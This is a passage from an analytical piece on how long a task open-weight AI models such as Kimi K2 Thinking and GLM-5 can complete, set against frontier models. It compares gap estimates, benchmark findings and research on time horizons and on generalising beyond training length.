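*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap, which gives about 18 hours for a current open-weight model. The nine-month gap from Kimi K2 Thinking gives about 7 hours. If that model's 58 minutes grew for a year at the frontier's rate, the result would be about 10 hours. The true figure could easily fall outside this range, since none of these estimates is a measurement of a current open-weight model.

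The lower end may be more accurate for software work. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI built to avoid leaked answers. Opus 4.6 was already on METR's chart in February 2026.

The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Kimi K2 Thinking's 15-minute horizon is within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small improvement in ability could change the horizon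 a lot.

Labs also report long single runs. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.1 reportedly built a Linux desktop in eight hours, and Moonshot says Kimi K2.6 spent 13 hours improving trading software, making more than 1,000 tool calls. These runs are much longer than nearly all of Beam's training rollouts. But they are demonstrations and don't show how often the models succeed, and neither lab says how long its model's training rollouts were. An agent can also run for hours on a task that a faster one would finish in minutes.

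Models can plausibly succeed on tasks longer than any they trained on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models could carry out more turns of a simple artificial task, and that more reasoning let them do more within a turn. The length of task a model can complete could therefore grow with model size even if training tasks stayed the same length. Summaries also help, because they split a very long task into shorter stretches, each closer to what the model practised. However, the four-step experiment shows that accuracy can fall quickly beyond the training length, at least in a small model.

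Measuring this in a large model would require success rates and the number of training rollouts for tasks of increasing length. Reflection has already published part of the rollout data for Beam.
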